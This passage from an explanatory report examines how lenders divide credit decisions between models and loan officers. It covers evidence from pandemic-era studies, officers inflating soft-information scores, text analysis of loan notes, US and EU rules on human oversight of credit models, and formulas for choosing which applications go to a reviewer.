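Here p and q are the default rates in the two groups, and the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 8% of the loans chosen by officers default and 12% of those chosen by the model do, the lender needs about 880 loans in each group. If each kind of disagreement arises on 5% of applications, the trial needs about 35,000 applications, because the draw lets only half of the disputed ones through. The African bank received 26,500 applications in four months,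 so a lender of that size could collect enough in under six months and then wait for the loans to reach the end of their terms.

The lender should also compare profit per application, counting refusals as zero and subtracting the cost of staff time, because officers could choose safer borrowers but turn away too many good ones. Approving a small random share of the applicants whom both the officers and the model refused would reveal mistakes they share.

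Overruling officers half the time might discourage them from investigating, as Stein's theory predicts. The lender could reduce this problem by following the officer's decision in, say, four cases out of five, but the trial would then take longer.

A trial should report results separately for strangers and for borrowers the officer has known for years. The Chinese company's officers all met applicants online for half an hour, so even a perfect version of that study would not have tested relationship lending. The banks that rely most on relationship lending are often too small to run such a trial alone. A bank that makes forty small business loans a year would have to pool its results with those of hundreds of other banks.

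## Where credit models fail and whether character can be turned into data

A trial like that would show how often officers catch a model's mistakes, but not why the model makes them. The cause affects whether a person can correct a mistake or will repeat it, and whether a lender could fix the problem with better data, including data made from an officer's opinion of the borrower.

### Five causes of error

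A model can't use a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose a bakery applies for a loan, and a hotel that buys a third of its bread is about to close. The bakery's accounts will look healthy until the orders stop. A loan officer can take the closure into account, but only if he learns of it before he decides, either because he knows the town or because he asks the right question.

Even with complete records, a lender may have too few similar borrowers to learn from. If only three of its 20,000 past loans went to drone makers, its model will in effect treat the next drone maker as a typical small manufacturer. An ordinary loan officer may know too little about drone makers to do better, so the remedy is a specialist or records pooled from many lenders.

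Lenders also see outcomes only for the loans they make. Suppose 1,000 new firms apply over several years and officers approve the 100 that impress them most. If five of those default, the bank's records will show a 5% default rate for new firms. The bank then trains a model on those records and lets it approve new firms without the officers. If 15% of the other 900 firms would default, the default rate across all 1,000 will be 14%, far above the 8.3% at which the bakery's bank breaks even. Keeping the officers would limit the losses, because they would continue to turn away weaker firms. But the bank can learn whether they refuse too many only by approving some of the firms they would refuse.

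Borrowers may change what they report once they know what raises their score. If applicants with at least $5,000 in the bank have defaulted less often, a lender may add the balance to its model. Some applicants will then borrow $5,000 from a relative for a week, and the balance will predict default less well. A loan officer can ask where the money came from, or question an income that looks too high for the job. But loan officers can be fooled too, and may be charmed by a business owner who couldn't fake three years of tax returns.

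Finally, credit models can fail when conditions move outside the range of their training data. In February 2020, a restaurant with full tables and a clean credit record looked like a good risk, and lenders had no recent data from a month in which governments closed restaurants. By mid-March, a loan officer could see the danger just by following the news. People should have their clearest advantage over models in such conditions, and the pandemic let researchers test whether they do.

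### Car loans before and after the pandemic began

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and manual decisions on American loans for new cars from 2018 to 2022. Lenders that package car loans into publicly sold bonds must give the securities regulator details of each loan, including whether software or a person underwrote it. Khoei used records of 4.45 million of these loans, 84% of them underwritten by software. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half its loans manually, and Fifth Third Bank used only people.

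Comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would be misleading, because lenders refer the harder cases to a credit analyst. The analyst can't fully see which factors drove the software's recommendation, and decides using the lender's guidelines and their own professional judgement.

Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the automated share jumped. Nissan had one at 720, where the share rose by 16 percentage points. Volkswagen had two, at 660 and 700, with rises of 20 and 24 points. Someone who scores 719 is much like someone who scores 721, so a difference in how often they default should come from how the lender made the decision. But most borrowers would have had the same kind of decision on either side of the threshold, so the method divides one difference by another:

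effect of automation = (default rate above − default rate below) / (automated share above − automated share below)

Suppose the default rate is 2.5% for borrowers just above a threshold and 2% for those just below it, while the automated shares are 30% and 20%. The effect of automation on the default rate is 0.5 percentage points divided by 0.1, or 5 percentage points. Khoei used about 180,000 loans within 20 points of a threshold to estimate how this effect changed when the pandemic began, with the results shown in the table.

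| Borrower defaulted within | Automated minus manual, before the pandemic | Change after it began | Average default rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 points | +3.6 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 0.5 points | +9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 1.6 points | +14.3 points | 2.7% |

No difference before the pandemic is statistically significant. The later changes are significant at the usual 5% level for 24 and 36 months, but only at the looser 10% level for 12 months. Khoei concludes that people adapted to the shock and models trained on older data did not.

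The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Khoei's averages imply that well under 1% of the later loans near the thresholds defaulted within 24 months. About 40% of those loans were automated, so even if every default had been on an automated loan, fewer than 2% of the automated loans would have defaulted. The extra 9.1 points therefore can't apply to automated loans in general, only to loans that a threshold moved from people to software. After the pandemic began, these were only about 6 in every 100, and the estimate is calculated by dividing by that small share, which magnifies any error. The 95% range for the 24-month estimate runs from about 1 to 17 points. The finding of no earlier difference is also imprecise, since the 36-month estimate is compatible with automated loans defaulting anywhere from 11 points less often to 15 points more often.

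Some of the later gap may come from the size of the loans rather than the choice of borrowers. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the thresholds became larger than manual ones, both in dollars and relative to the car's value, and carried higher interest rates. The borrowers' incomes did not change noticeably. Khoei infers that underwriters lent less because they expected layoffs and knew that government support had inflated credit scores, but loan records can't show what underwriters were thinking. If smaller loans explain the result, lenders could have gained much of the benefit without judging individual borrowers, by lowering the software's loan limits. The gap also narrowed over the following years, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with newer data.

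Khoei then compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. Default rates at the fully automated lenders rose relative to those at the mixed lenders, by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months, 1.9 at 24 and 2.6 at 36. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or loans that were large relative to the car's value. In the earlier experiment by Jansen and colleagues, software had its biggest advantage over people when assessing this kind of risky borrower. The two studies therefore conflict on where people are most useful, unless the pandemic reversed the pattern.

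The lenders started with very different default rates, which also weakens the comparison between them. Before the pandemic, 0.4% of loans at the fully automated lenders defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.5% at the mixed lenders. If both rates had then halved, the automated lenders' rate would have fallen by 0.2 percentage points and the mixed lenders' by 1.25. The automated lenders would appear to have done 1.05 points worse, though no model had failed. Default rates did fall across the whole sample, from about 1.9% to 0.5%, judging by Khoei's averages. Khoei allows for borrowers' credit scores and incomes in each period, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

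A lender that wants people to take over in a crisis also needs enough underwriters. Khoei reports that mixed lenders moved only 2.6 percentage points of their lending from software to people, and suggests that they couldn't hire and train underwriters fast enough. People had handled about 24% of these lenders' loans, so the shift would have given them about 11% more work. But other figures in the study suggest the shift may not have happened. Near the thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen, the automated share seems to have risen from 28% before the pandemic to about 41% afterwards.

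### Online lenders that stopped lending

A lender without loan officers can withdraw from the market when it doubts its credit model. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) examined lending to small businesses through a large online platform in March 2020. The platform's lenders relied strictly on hard information, such as credit scores and bank statements. Applications rose sharply early in the month, but lenders left the platform, and applicants' chances of receiving an offer collapsed.

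According to Khoei's summary of the research, the economists attribute the withdrawal to lenders' models becoming unreliable as conditions diverged from the training data. Lenders that stayed kept their terms essentially unchanged. An earlier version, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, instead emphasised that lenders had become financially constrained and could no longer fund new loans.

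Both explanations may be right, since investors have good reason not to fund loans selected by a model they no longer trust. But loan officers would have helped only a lender that still had money to lend. And because so many lenders stopped, there are few later loans from which to judge how badly their models would have performed. The immediate harm to a bakery that needed cash that month was that it couldn't get a loan at all, whereas the car-loan study measures loans that lenders perhaps should not have made.

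### Long-standing customers of Italian banks

Relationship lending should help in a month like that, because a banker who has known a firm for years may be able to tell a temporary closure from a failing business. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) tested whether long relationships still protected borrowers at banks that used AI to assess them. They combined Italian loan records for 2019 and 2020 with a survey of banks' investments in AI. The data cover 124 banks and about 170,000 firms. Nine banks used AI to assess borrowers at the start, and 14 did by the end.

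Every firm in the study borrowed from at least two banks, so the economists could compare the credit one firm got from different lenders in the same quarter. This comparison removes most differences in how much firms needed to borrow.

At banks without AI, long relationships worked somewhat like insurance. In 2019, firms with longer relationships got less new credit and paid higher interest, which the economists attribute to banks taking advantage of customers who would find it hard to leave. In the pandemic year the pattern reversed, and firms with relationships about 2.7 times as long got an estimated 1.4% more in term loans and paid interest rates 0.09 percentage points lower.

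The AI banks did not change their treatment of long-standing customers in this way. They offered these customers better terms than other banks did in 2019, and in 2020 the terms at the two kinds of bank were statistically indistinguishable. The AI banks gave long-standing customers no extra protection in the crisis, but had charged them less beforehand. Which kind of bank is better for a firm therefore depends on how often it expects to need help in a crisis.

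Longer lending relationships still protected some firms during the pandemic. They were associated with about 5% more in term loans, but only about 2% more if the firm's main lender was an AI bank that supplied half its credit. Their effects on investment and wage bills shrank much less.

Gambacorta and colleagues measured soft information only by how long the bank had dealt with the firm. They knew which banks used AI but not which loans it affected or whether a person made the decision. They also did not compare defaults, so they can't say which banks lent more wisely. The method leaves out firms with only one bank, which probably depend most on what their banker knows about them.

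### Turning an officer's opinion into a score

A bank could try to use both a model and its loan officers' knowledge by having the officers convert what they know into numbers. In *Hardening Soft Information*, Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) examined this process at a large European bank, using 550 loan applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had annual sales of €150 million to €1 billion.

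The bank's software first calculated a rating from the firm's accounts and repayment records. A loan officer then answered a questionnaire on topics such as the firm's strategy and the quality of its management, and a formula used the answers to adjust the rating. The officer didn't know the formula, but could try different answers before saving them. The officer could then propose an override and explain it in writing. Headquarters had to approve any override that improved the rating, but no senior manager had to approve the questionnaire answers.

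The officers' use of these two methods depended on how far they worked from headquarters. The table compares a branch closer to headquarters than 90% of the others with one farther away than 90%.

| Estimated chance that the officer | Near headquarters | Far from headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the rating through the questionnaire | 21.5% | 47.6% |
| Improves the rating through the questionnaire | 1.5% | 17% |
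| Overrides the rating with a written explanation | 24.2% | 4.9% |

Filomeni and colleagues suspect that distant officers, whose bonuses depended partly on how much they lent, were inflating ratings by the method that headquarters was less likely to check. The officers avoided written explanations because senior staff they hardly knew would review them. The branches also differ in other ways, and distant officers may have had more good news to report, but managers seem to have been suspicious too. The study found that among firms with the same final rating, those whose branch was further from the office approving the loan received less credit, especially if the rating included positive soft information. Lending less to these firms protects the bank against exaggeration but penalises a sound firm whose officer answered honestly.

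Other banks have had similar trouble. Filomeni and colleagues report that Berg and co-authors, and also Mosk, found officers at another European bank rescoring applications several times to get them approved. Brown and co-authors found that officers at nine Swiss banks used their discretion to cancel out changes in customers' statistical ratings, and that these adjustments were largely unrelated to how the loans later performed. In *How Does Organizational Form Matter?*, Liberti (2005) found that a foreign bank in Argentina relied more on hard information, relative to soft, for loans that went to higher levels for approval.

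So officers change what they report once it counts towards a score, as borrowers do. A mark of four out of five for management quality partly reflects the manager and partly reflects how much the officer wants the loan approved. A model could learn to discount generous officers' marks if it had enough of their past loans to compare. It would have to do this separately for different branches or officers, because Filomeni and colleagues found, in the version of the study published in 2021, that the link between these adjustments and later loan performance varied with distance.

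### What software can read in an officer's notes

A questionnaire misses whatever the bank didn't think to ask. An officer can put it in a written note, and software can now read thousands of notes. Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues, in *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, tested a simple way of doing this on a set of 550 mid-sized corporate applications from the same period. They counted positive and negative words in the officers' comments:

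sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / total words

The researchers began with an English list of financial terms, translated it into Italian and added words from the applications, such as "repayment" on the positive side and "litigation" on the negative side. Applications with more positive comments were more likely to be approved, though the strength of this link varied with the branch's distance from headquarters. The researchers also found that the comments strongly predicted default after accounting for the firm's rating, size and collateral. This suggests that officers had written down information that the rating did not include. However, the evidence comes from one bank and one year, and from much larger firms than most small business lenders serve.

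Counting positive and negative words can also misread a comment. "The litigation ended and repayment resumed" is good news, but it scores zero because its one negative word cancels its one positive word. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, can take account of how the words fit together. Chen and colleagues used one to sort officers' comments by topic, but the officers made the lending decisions, so the study does not show that a language model could have made them from the comments.

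A language model can understand text and still be poor at predicting default. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT written descriptions of loans from the American online lender LendingClub and asked it to act as the borrower and predict whether and when it would repay. Combining these predictions with those of a conventional machine-learning model produced no gain distinguishable from zero in predicting a loan's outcome. GPT's raw predictions were also worse than assigning every loan the average outcome, which the researchers suspect reflects bias in its training text.

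This is a poor test of whether GPT can read soft information, because it received a credit profile rather than an account of a visit to the borrower. The result is still a reason not to ask a general language model for a verdict. A lender would do better to have it pick out specific facts, such as whether a lawsuit is over, and then test whether they improve a model trained on actual repayments.

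An officer's written assessment can also reflect how much the borrower talks. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025), which compares officers' loan assessments with versions refined by generative AI, points out that officers may write more when borrowers emphasise their strengths, and less when borrowers say little, because the officers then struggle to uncover hidden risks. A long, favourable note may therefore show that the borrower is a good talker. One assessment says of a borrower that "no obvious factors might affect his willingness to repay", which an officer could write after a careful inquiry or none at all. AI can make such a sentence clearer, but it can't add information that the officer didn't gather.

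Applicants' own statements have the same problem in a stronger form. Someone writing in her second language may sound less reliable than she is, and a model may treat her spelling as a sign of risk. She can ask a chatbot to polish the statement, but so can everyone else, including people who intend to mislead the lender. If most applicants do this, lenders will learn little from style. Officers' notes can also express prejudice, in phrases such as "good family", and a language model may pass it on in a score that looks neutral. Lenders could check for this by changing only the name or the style of a statement and seeing whether the score changes.

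### Who would gather the information

Even software that reads notes well depends on loan officers to write them. The officers whose comments Cerchiello and colleagues studied learned about firms from interviews and visits to their plants. They wrote for a manager who would decide on the loan, and they knew that headquarters monitored their work. If a language model made the decision instead, officers could learn which phrases raised the score, as they could by trying out answers to the questionnaire. The model's predictions could then get worse, even if it interpreted the new notes correctly, because it was trained on notes written for a different purpose.

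Officers with no say over a loan might also stop looking for information about the borrower, as Stein's theory predicts. Written overrides are scarce at distant branches, which fits the theory, although officers there may have known things they chose not to write down.

A credit score does not always discourage officers from gathering information. Filomeni and colleagues describe an experiment by Paravisini and Schoar at a Colombian bank, which introduced a new score at randomly chosen branches. Credit committees at those branches became more likely to reach a decision. Much of the benefit came from officers supplying more reliable information because they knew the committee would see a score, since an officer who expects a check has less reason to exaggerate. But the committee still made the decision, so an officer's findings could affect it.

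Lenders can also pay people to collect information for a decision they don't control, as the Chinese lender in Liu's study did with its field staff. This works well for items on a list, such as accounts and photographs, but it is harder to get staff to notice what isn't on the list, such as a hotel that is about to stop buying a bakery's bread. Paying for accuracy improved neighbours' rankings in Maharashtra, and a lender could similarly have its field staff predict whether each borrower will repay and pay them more when they are right. But staff would wait months or years for the reward, and they would never learn whether the applicants the model refused would have repaid.

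A language model could gather some of the information by interviewing the applicant. It could ask the baker why she missed two payments, follow up on her answer and request the bank statement that shows her former husband emptying the account. Such an interview would be cheap enough for a $1,000 loan, and it suits explanations that documents can confirm. But it would include only what she chose to say. To learn about the hotel, the lender would need another source, which at present is often a loan officer who knows the town.

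## What supervisors and loan programmes require of the lender

A bank that wanted a language model to interview the baker and a credit model to decide on her loan would also have to satisfy its regulators, whose rules apply even if no borrower complains. Few American or European rules require a person to make the credit decision. Most require either that someone oversee the model or only an explanation and a record.

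### What American law treats as a sound score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers business and farm loans as well as consumer credit. It distinguishes sound scoring systems from judgemental ones by their statistical quality, regardless of whether a person takes part.

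Under the definitions published by the CFPB, a scoring system assesses applicants mechanically, and may settle the result alone or together with other information. It qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

- Its data compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose is to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
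- Its builders developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictions accurate.

Every other method is a "judgmental system", even if software runs it from start to finish. A points formula that a manager made up and never tested counts as one, and so does a machine-learning model that no longer predicts well.

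A lender may buy a system from a vendor or build one from several lenders' data, but it must test the system on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the bakery's bank buys a score and finds three years later that applicants in the top band default as often as those in the band below, it must adjust the score or lose the legal status that goes with it.

The regulation sets no timetable for these checks. The CFPB suggests comparing late payments across score ranges, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the people used to validate the system, though neither check would have given much warning of the pandemic.

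The distinction mainly affects how lenders may use age. A sound system may use age to predict repayment, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A judgemental system may consider age only to assess something demonstrably linked to creditworthiness. Neither system may use race or sex, and neither needs a person to make the decision.

### Reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, as set out in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the application, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

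A lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, the baker has 125 points and the pass mark is about 175.

| Factor | Baker's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's payment record | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Years in business | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 40 | 5 |
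| Bank balance | 45 | 40 | None |

The bank would list her payment record first and her years in business second. Models built from many decision trees don't assign points this way, but the rules allow any method that gives substantially similar results.

The notice can still be brief. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must name a factor that mattered even if its connection to creditworthiness looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. The CJEU required a much fuller explanation in CK's case.

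In a partly automated system, the source of the reasons depends on who refused her and when:

- If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it used.
- If she passed the score and an officer then refused her, they must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score had also used the same facts.
- If her score fell into a "gray band" between approval and refusal and an officer then refused her, they must come from both.
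- If a fixed rule triggered the refusal, such as a ban on lending to anyone who has been bankrupt, the lender must name that factor.

A bank that refers cases to staff therefore needs a record of what each officer relied on. The reasons for a refusal must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. An officer who refuses the bakery because a hotel that buys its bread is about to close can give that reason in the file and in the notice, but he cannot properly list a bad feeling about the owner. Regulation B does not require reasons for an approval, so it restricts the use of soft information against borrowers more than its use in their favour.

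Small firms get nearly the same protection as consumers. If a business had revenue of $1 million or less in its last financial year, or is just starting up, the lender may tell the owner of a refusal orally and may explain the right to reasons when the owner applies. A larger firm gets written reasons only if it asks in writing within 60 days. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all of these notices and reasons orally.

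### Withdrawn circulars and a narrower rule

The CFPB issued two circulars about credit refusals by algorithm. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the nearest item on a sample form when the true reason was something else. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", according to *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, a summary by the trade association America's Credit Unions.

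Lenders lost an interpretation of the law but kept the duty, because the regulation and its official comments still require specific and accurate reasons.

The changes to Regulation B itself matter more. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach disadvantaged groups.

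Under the effects test, a lender could violate Regulation B without meaning to discriminate if its practice put a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender could not justify it. The test suited credit models, which can produce unequal refusals without data on an applicant's race. Regulation B now covers only intentional discrimination, which still includes an officer treating Black applicants worse because of their race.

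The change may therefore make staff discretion a greater legal risk than software. The CFPB said in a 2024 version of its comments that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and that unequal treatment could arise where a lender combined a score with individual discretion. Lenders also have less reason under Regulation B to check whether a model refuses one group disproportionately, although other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, still apply.

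The courts may reverse the change. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the Act itself allows claims based on effects. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Perera (2026) reports in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that the CFPB urged the judge in November to uphold the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). The narrower rule remains in force while both cases continue.

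States can add their own duties. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have required lenders to assess the impact of high-risk systems and offer refused applicants an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while they debated a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not reflect what a Colorado lender must do now.

### Oversight of models at American banks

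Bank supervisors worry that one faulty model could lead a bank to misjudge thousands of loans. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaces the main guidance from 2011, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

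The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many or complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. A bank with $12 billion in assets, large by the standards of the FDIC's survey, would generally be exempt if it had only a few simple models.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This definition would cover a machine-learning system that estimates default risk from past loans, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or a fixed rule that refuses applicants who recently went bankrupt.

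The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these systems are new and changing quickly. SR 26-2 therefore gives no specific advice on a language model that interviews applicants or summarises officers' notes, but a bank's general risk controls should still cover it. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

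Human oversight in SR 26-2 is mostly "effective challenge", in which people with relevant expertise critically examine a model from its development to its everyday use. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. This resembles meaningful human review, except that the reviewers examine the model instead of one applicant's case.

A bank that built its model from loans to shops and restaurants might want to use it for loans to drone makers. Under the guidance, it would be sound practice to consider further analysis of the new use and its limits. The bank would normally validate a model before first using it, though an urgent need can justify starting earlier with limits on use or closer monitoring. It would then compare the model's predictions with how the loans performed. If they differed increasingly, the bank might correct the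 model's output, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. Lowering the software's limits on car loans early in the pandemic would have been a correction to the output.

When a model's rating depends heavily on expert judgement, as with the European bank's questionnaire on management quality, the guidance also recommends testing that judgement against outcomes. A bank could then see whether firms with higher marks for management defaulted less often.

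How much of this work a bank should do depends on what it uses the model for and the size of the portfolio the model affects. SR 26-2 does not call for a person to decide any individual loan. The guidance is also unenforceable, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

### The end of the SBA's small business score

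The SBA guarantees small business loans, so it can attach conditions that an ordinary regulator does not. Until March 2026, it used FICO's Small Business Scoring Service (SBSS) score to screen applications for 7(a) Small Loans, which can be up to $350,000. Lenders received the score through E-Tran, the SBA's electronic application system. On 1 March, the SBA stopped supplying it and told lenders to rely on their own credit analysis.

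Current requirements come from the SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), a notice of 20 February. It replaced the underwriting changes in a notice of the same name that the SBA had published on 16 January. Both let lenders use scores of their own, but the January notice allowed a business score "only" in addition to the lender's normal credit analysis. The February notice drops that sentence and allows a score as part of the analysis of credit history, if:

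- the lender's main federal regulator permits the model;
- the lender uses it for similar-sized loans without an SBA guarantee;
- the model does not rely solely on consumer credit scores.

The lender must record the score and its acceptable range in a credit memorandum, the written case for the loan. Specialist companies that make only SBA loans may also use scoring. In January the SBA told these companies to submit their models for review every year, but in February it said only that it might ask for the models periodically.

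A good score does not remove the need to show that the business can repay. The lender must calculate the debt service coverage ratio:

coverage = operating cash flow / debt service

Operating cash flow must be at least 1.10 times debt service. Operating cash flow means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, with some permitted adjustments. Debt service means the principal and interest due on all the firm's business debts, including the new loan.

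Suppose the bakery owes $30,000 a year on existing debts and the new loan would add $20,000. With an operating cash flow of $60,000, its ratio is 1.2 and it passes. With $54,000, the ratio is 1.08, and the lender would have to use the procedures for a standard 7(a) loan or for SBA Express, a separate programme that the change does not affect.

The lender must also check the firm's debts against the two most recent months of activity in its main bank account. If the ratio is high enough and the bank activity confirms the debts, the SBA considers the repayment test met. A business that has not opened and has no debts needs no bank statements, and the lender can use projections that reach the required ratio within a year of funding. Somebody has to choose the assumptions behind those projections, and those assumptions may affect the outcome more than any score does.

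The memorandum must explain why the borrower can't get credit elsewhere and discuss any liens, court judgments or pending lawsuits, "including divorce proceedings". For loans above $50,000 with at least half the money going to working capital, the memorandum must also justify that use. These requirements could bring the baker's divorce into the file, but not necessarily her explanation for the missed payments.

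The SBA has replaced its own screening score with a cash-flow test and more written analysis. An experienced officer may do this work better than software, but the February notice does not require a person to make the decision. A lender could have software calculate the ratio, apply the lender's own score and draft the memorandum, as long as this matched its practice on similar loans without a guarantee.

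### Human judgement in European bank ratings

EU bank capital rules come closer to requiring a person to consider what the model leaves out. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money so that they can absorb losses. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own ratings to calculate how much of this money it needs, and it generally needs less for a borrower with a lower estimated risk of default. Improving a borrower's rating can therefore help the bank as well as the borrower.

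Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies when a bank uses statistical models to assign the ratings it uses to calculate its capital requirements. The bank must use human judgement and oversight to review the ratings and to make sure that staff use the models properly. The reviews should aim to find and limit errors caused by the models' weaknesses. Human judgements must take account of all relevant information the models leave out, and the bank must document how it combines these judgements with the models' results.

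This would cover the hotel that is about to stop buying the bakery's bread, if someone at the bank knew about it. But the article governs how a bank rates borrowers and calculates capital, not who must approve a loan. The same regulation does require the ratings to play an essential role in credit approval. Still, the ECB found that some large banks let models decide small consumer loans, which suggests that supervisors do not read the rules as requiring a person to approve each one.

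Article 172 requires a bank to set out when staff may override a rating or the information behind it, and who may approve an override. The bank must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans later performed, including the results for each person. The mixed quality of the African bank's overrides shows why this is useful.

Results for one officer can mislead, though. Suppose an officer improves the ratings of 40 borrowers who each have a true default risk of 5%. On average, two would default, but there is about a one in seven chance that four or more would through bad luck alone. To judge overrides fairly, a bank would need several years of them from an average officer, or the combined overrides of a group of officers with similar habits.

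For loans to companies that the bank does not treat as retail customers, Article 173 also requires an independent party that does not directly benefit from the lending decision to complete or approve the rating. This rule addresses the inflated ratings that Filomeni and colleagues suspected at distant branches. However, the independent reviewer may know less about the firm than the loan officer does, a drawback that Stein's theory predicts.

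The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU bank supervisors, covers the loan decision more directly in its guidelines on loan origination and monitoring. Under the guidelines, which have applied to new loans since June 2021, banks should specify the products, customer groups and limits for which they allow automated decisions. They should also understand their models' assumptions and limitations, test the output against actual results, and have procedures for overriding a model or passing a case to someone more senior.

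The guidelines permit automatic approval but leave the limits to each bank, so they do not set a loan size above which a person must decide. Supervisors and banks must make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

Under the guidelines, staff should also not take part in a credit decision if they have a personal relationship with the borrower, or a professional one outside their work for the bank. An officer could still lend to a baker he has known for six years as a customer, but not to his own sister. This rule keeps most of the knowledge that relationship lending depends on and removes the ties most likely to distort a decision.

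The table sets these rules beside two from earlier sections, FHA manual underwriting and the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Loans covered | Human role required |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | US consumer, business and farm credit | None in the decision; the lender must explain refusals |
| SR 26-2 | Loans assessed by models, mainly at US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Experts should oversee the model, but the guidance is not enforceable |
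| SBA notice of February 2026 | 7(a) Small Loans, up to $350,000 | None stated for the decision; the lender must write a credit memorandum |
| FHA manual underwriting | FHA mortgages that the scorecard refers, and some others | A person decides |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Articles 172 and 174 | Loans that EU banks rate with their own models to calculate capital | People review ratings; the bank records and analyses overrides |
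| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 173 | Non-retail company loans rated in this way | An independent party completes or approves the rating |
| European Banking Authority guidelines | Most new consumer and business loans by EU banks | Staff oversee the model and can override it; each bank sets limits on automation |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Credit to individuals assessed by a high-risk AI system | Trained people oversee the system |

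## Ways to divide decisions between model and person

Most of these rules let the lender choose which applications a person sees. Lenders commonly let software decide applications with high or low scores and send those in between to staff. The best width for that middle band depends on what a loan earns or loses, what a review costs, and how well the reviewer can tell good borrowers from bad ones with the same score.

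### Which scores are worth referring

Suppose a bank earns $5,000 on a $50,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $25,000 if she defaults. These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below. If software approves an applicant whose probability of default is p, the bank can expect to earn:

5,000(1 − p) − 25,000p = 5,000 − 30,000p

This falls to zero when p is 16.7%. Without reviewers, the bank should approve everyone below that cut-off and refuse everyone above it.

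Now add a reviewer who costs $400 per application. Among applicants with the same score, he rejects 60% of those who would default and 20% of those who would repay. The bank therefore lends to 40% of the future defaulters and 80% of the good payers, and can expect to earn:

0.8 × 5,000(1 − p) − 0.4 × 25,000p − 400 = 3,600 − 14,000p

A review earns more than automatic approval when 3,600 − 14,000p is greater than 5,000 − 30,000p, that is, when p is above 8.75%. It earns more than automatic refusal, which earns nothing, when 3,600 − 14,000p is above zero, that is, when p is below 25.7%. The bank should refer applicants with p between about 8.8% and 25.7% for review and let software decide the rest.

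With a less accurate reviewer, who rejects 40% of future defaulters and 30% of good payers, the bank's expected earnings from a review become 3,100 − 18,500p, and the same two comparisons give a band from about 16.5% to 16.8%. Even for an applicant exactly at the cut-off, where a review is most useful, this reviewer adds only $17, compared with $1,267 for the better one. The band almost disappears because this reviewer is worse at telling defaulters from good payers, even though the model's uncertainty about these applicants is unchanged.

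For any loan, let G be the gain on repayment, L the loss on default and c the cost of a review. If the reviewer rejects a share d of defaulters and a share f of good payers, the ends of the band are:

lower end = (fG + c) / (fG + dL)

upper end = ((1 − f)G − c) / ((1 − f)G + (1 − d)L)

A band exists only if:

d − f > c(G + L) / (GL)

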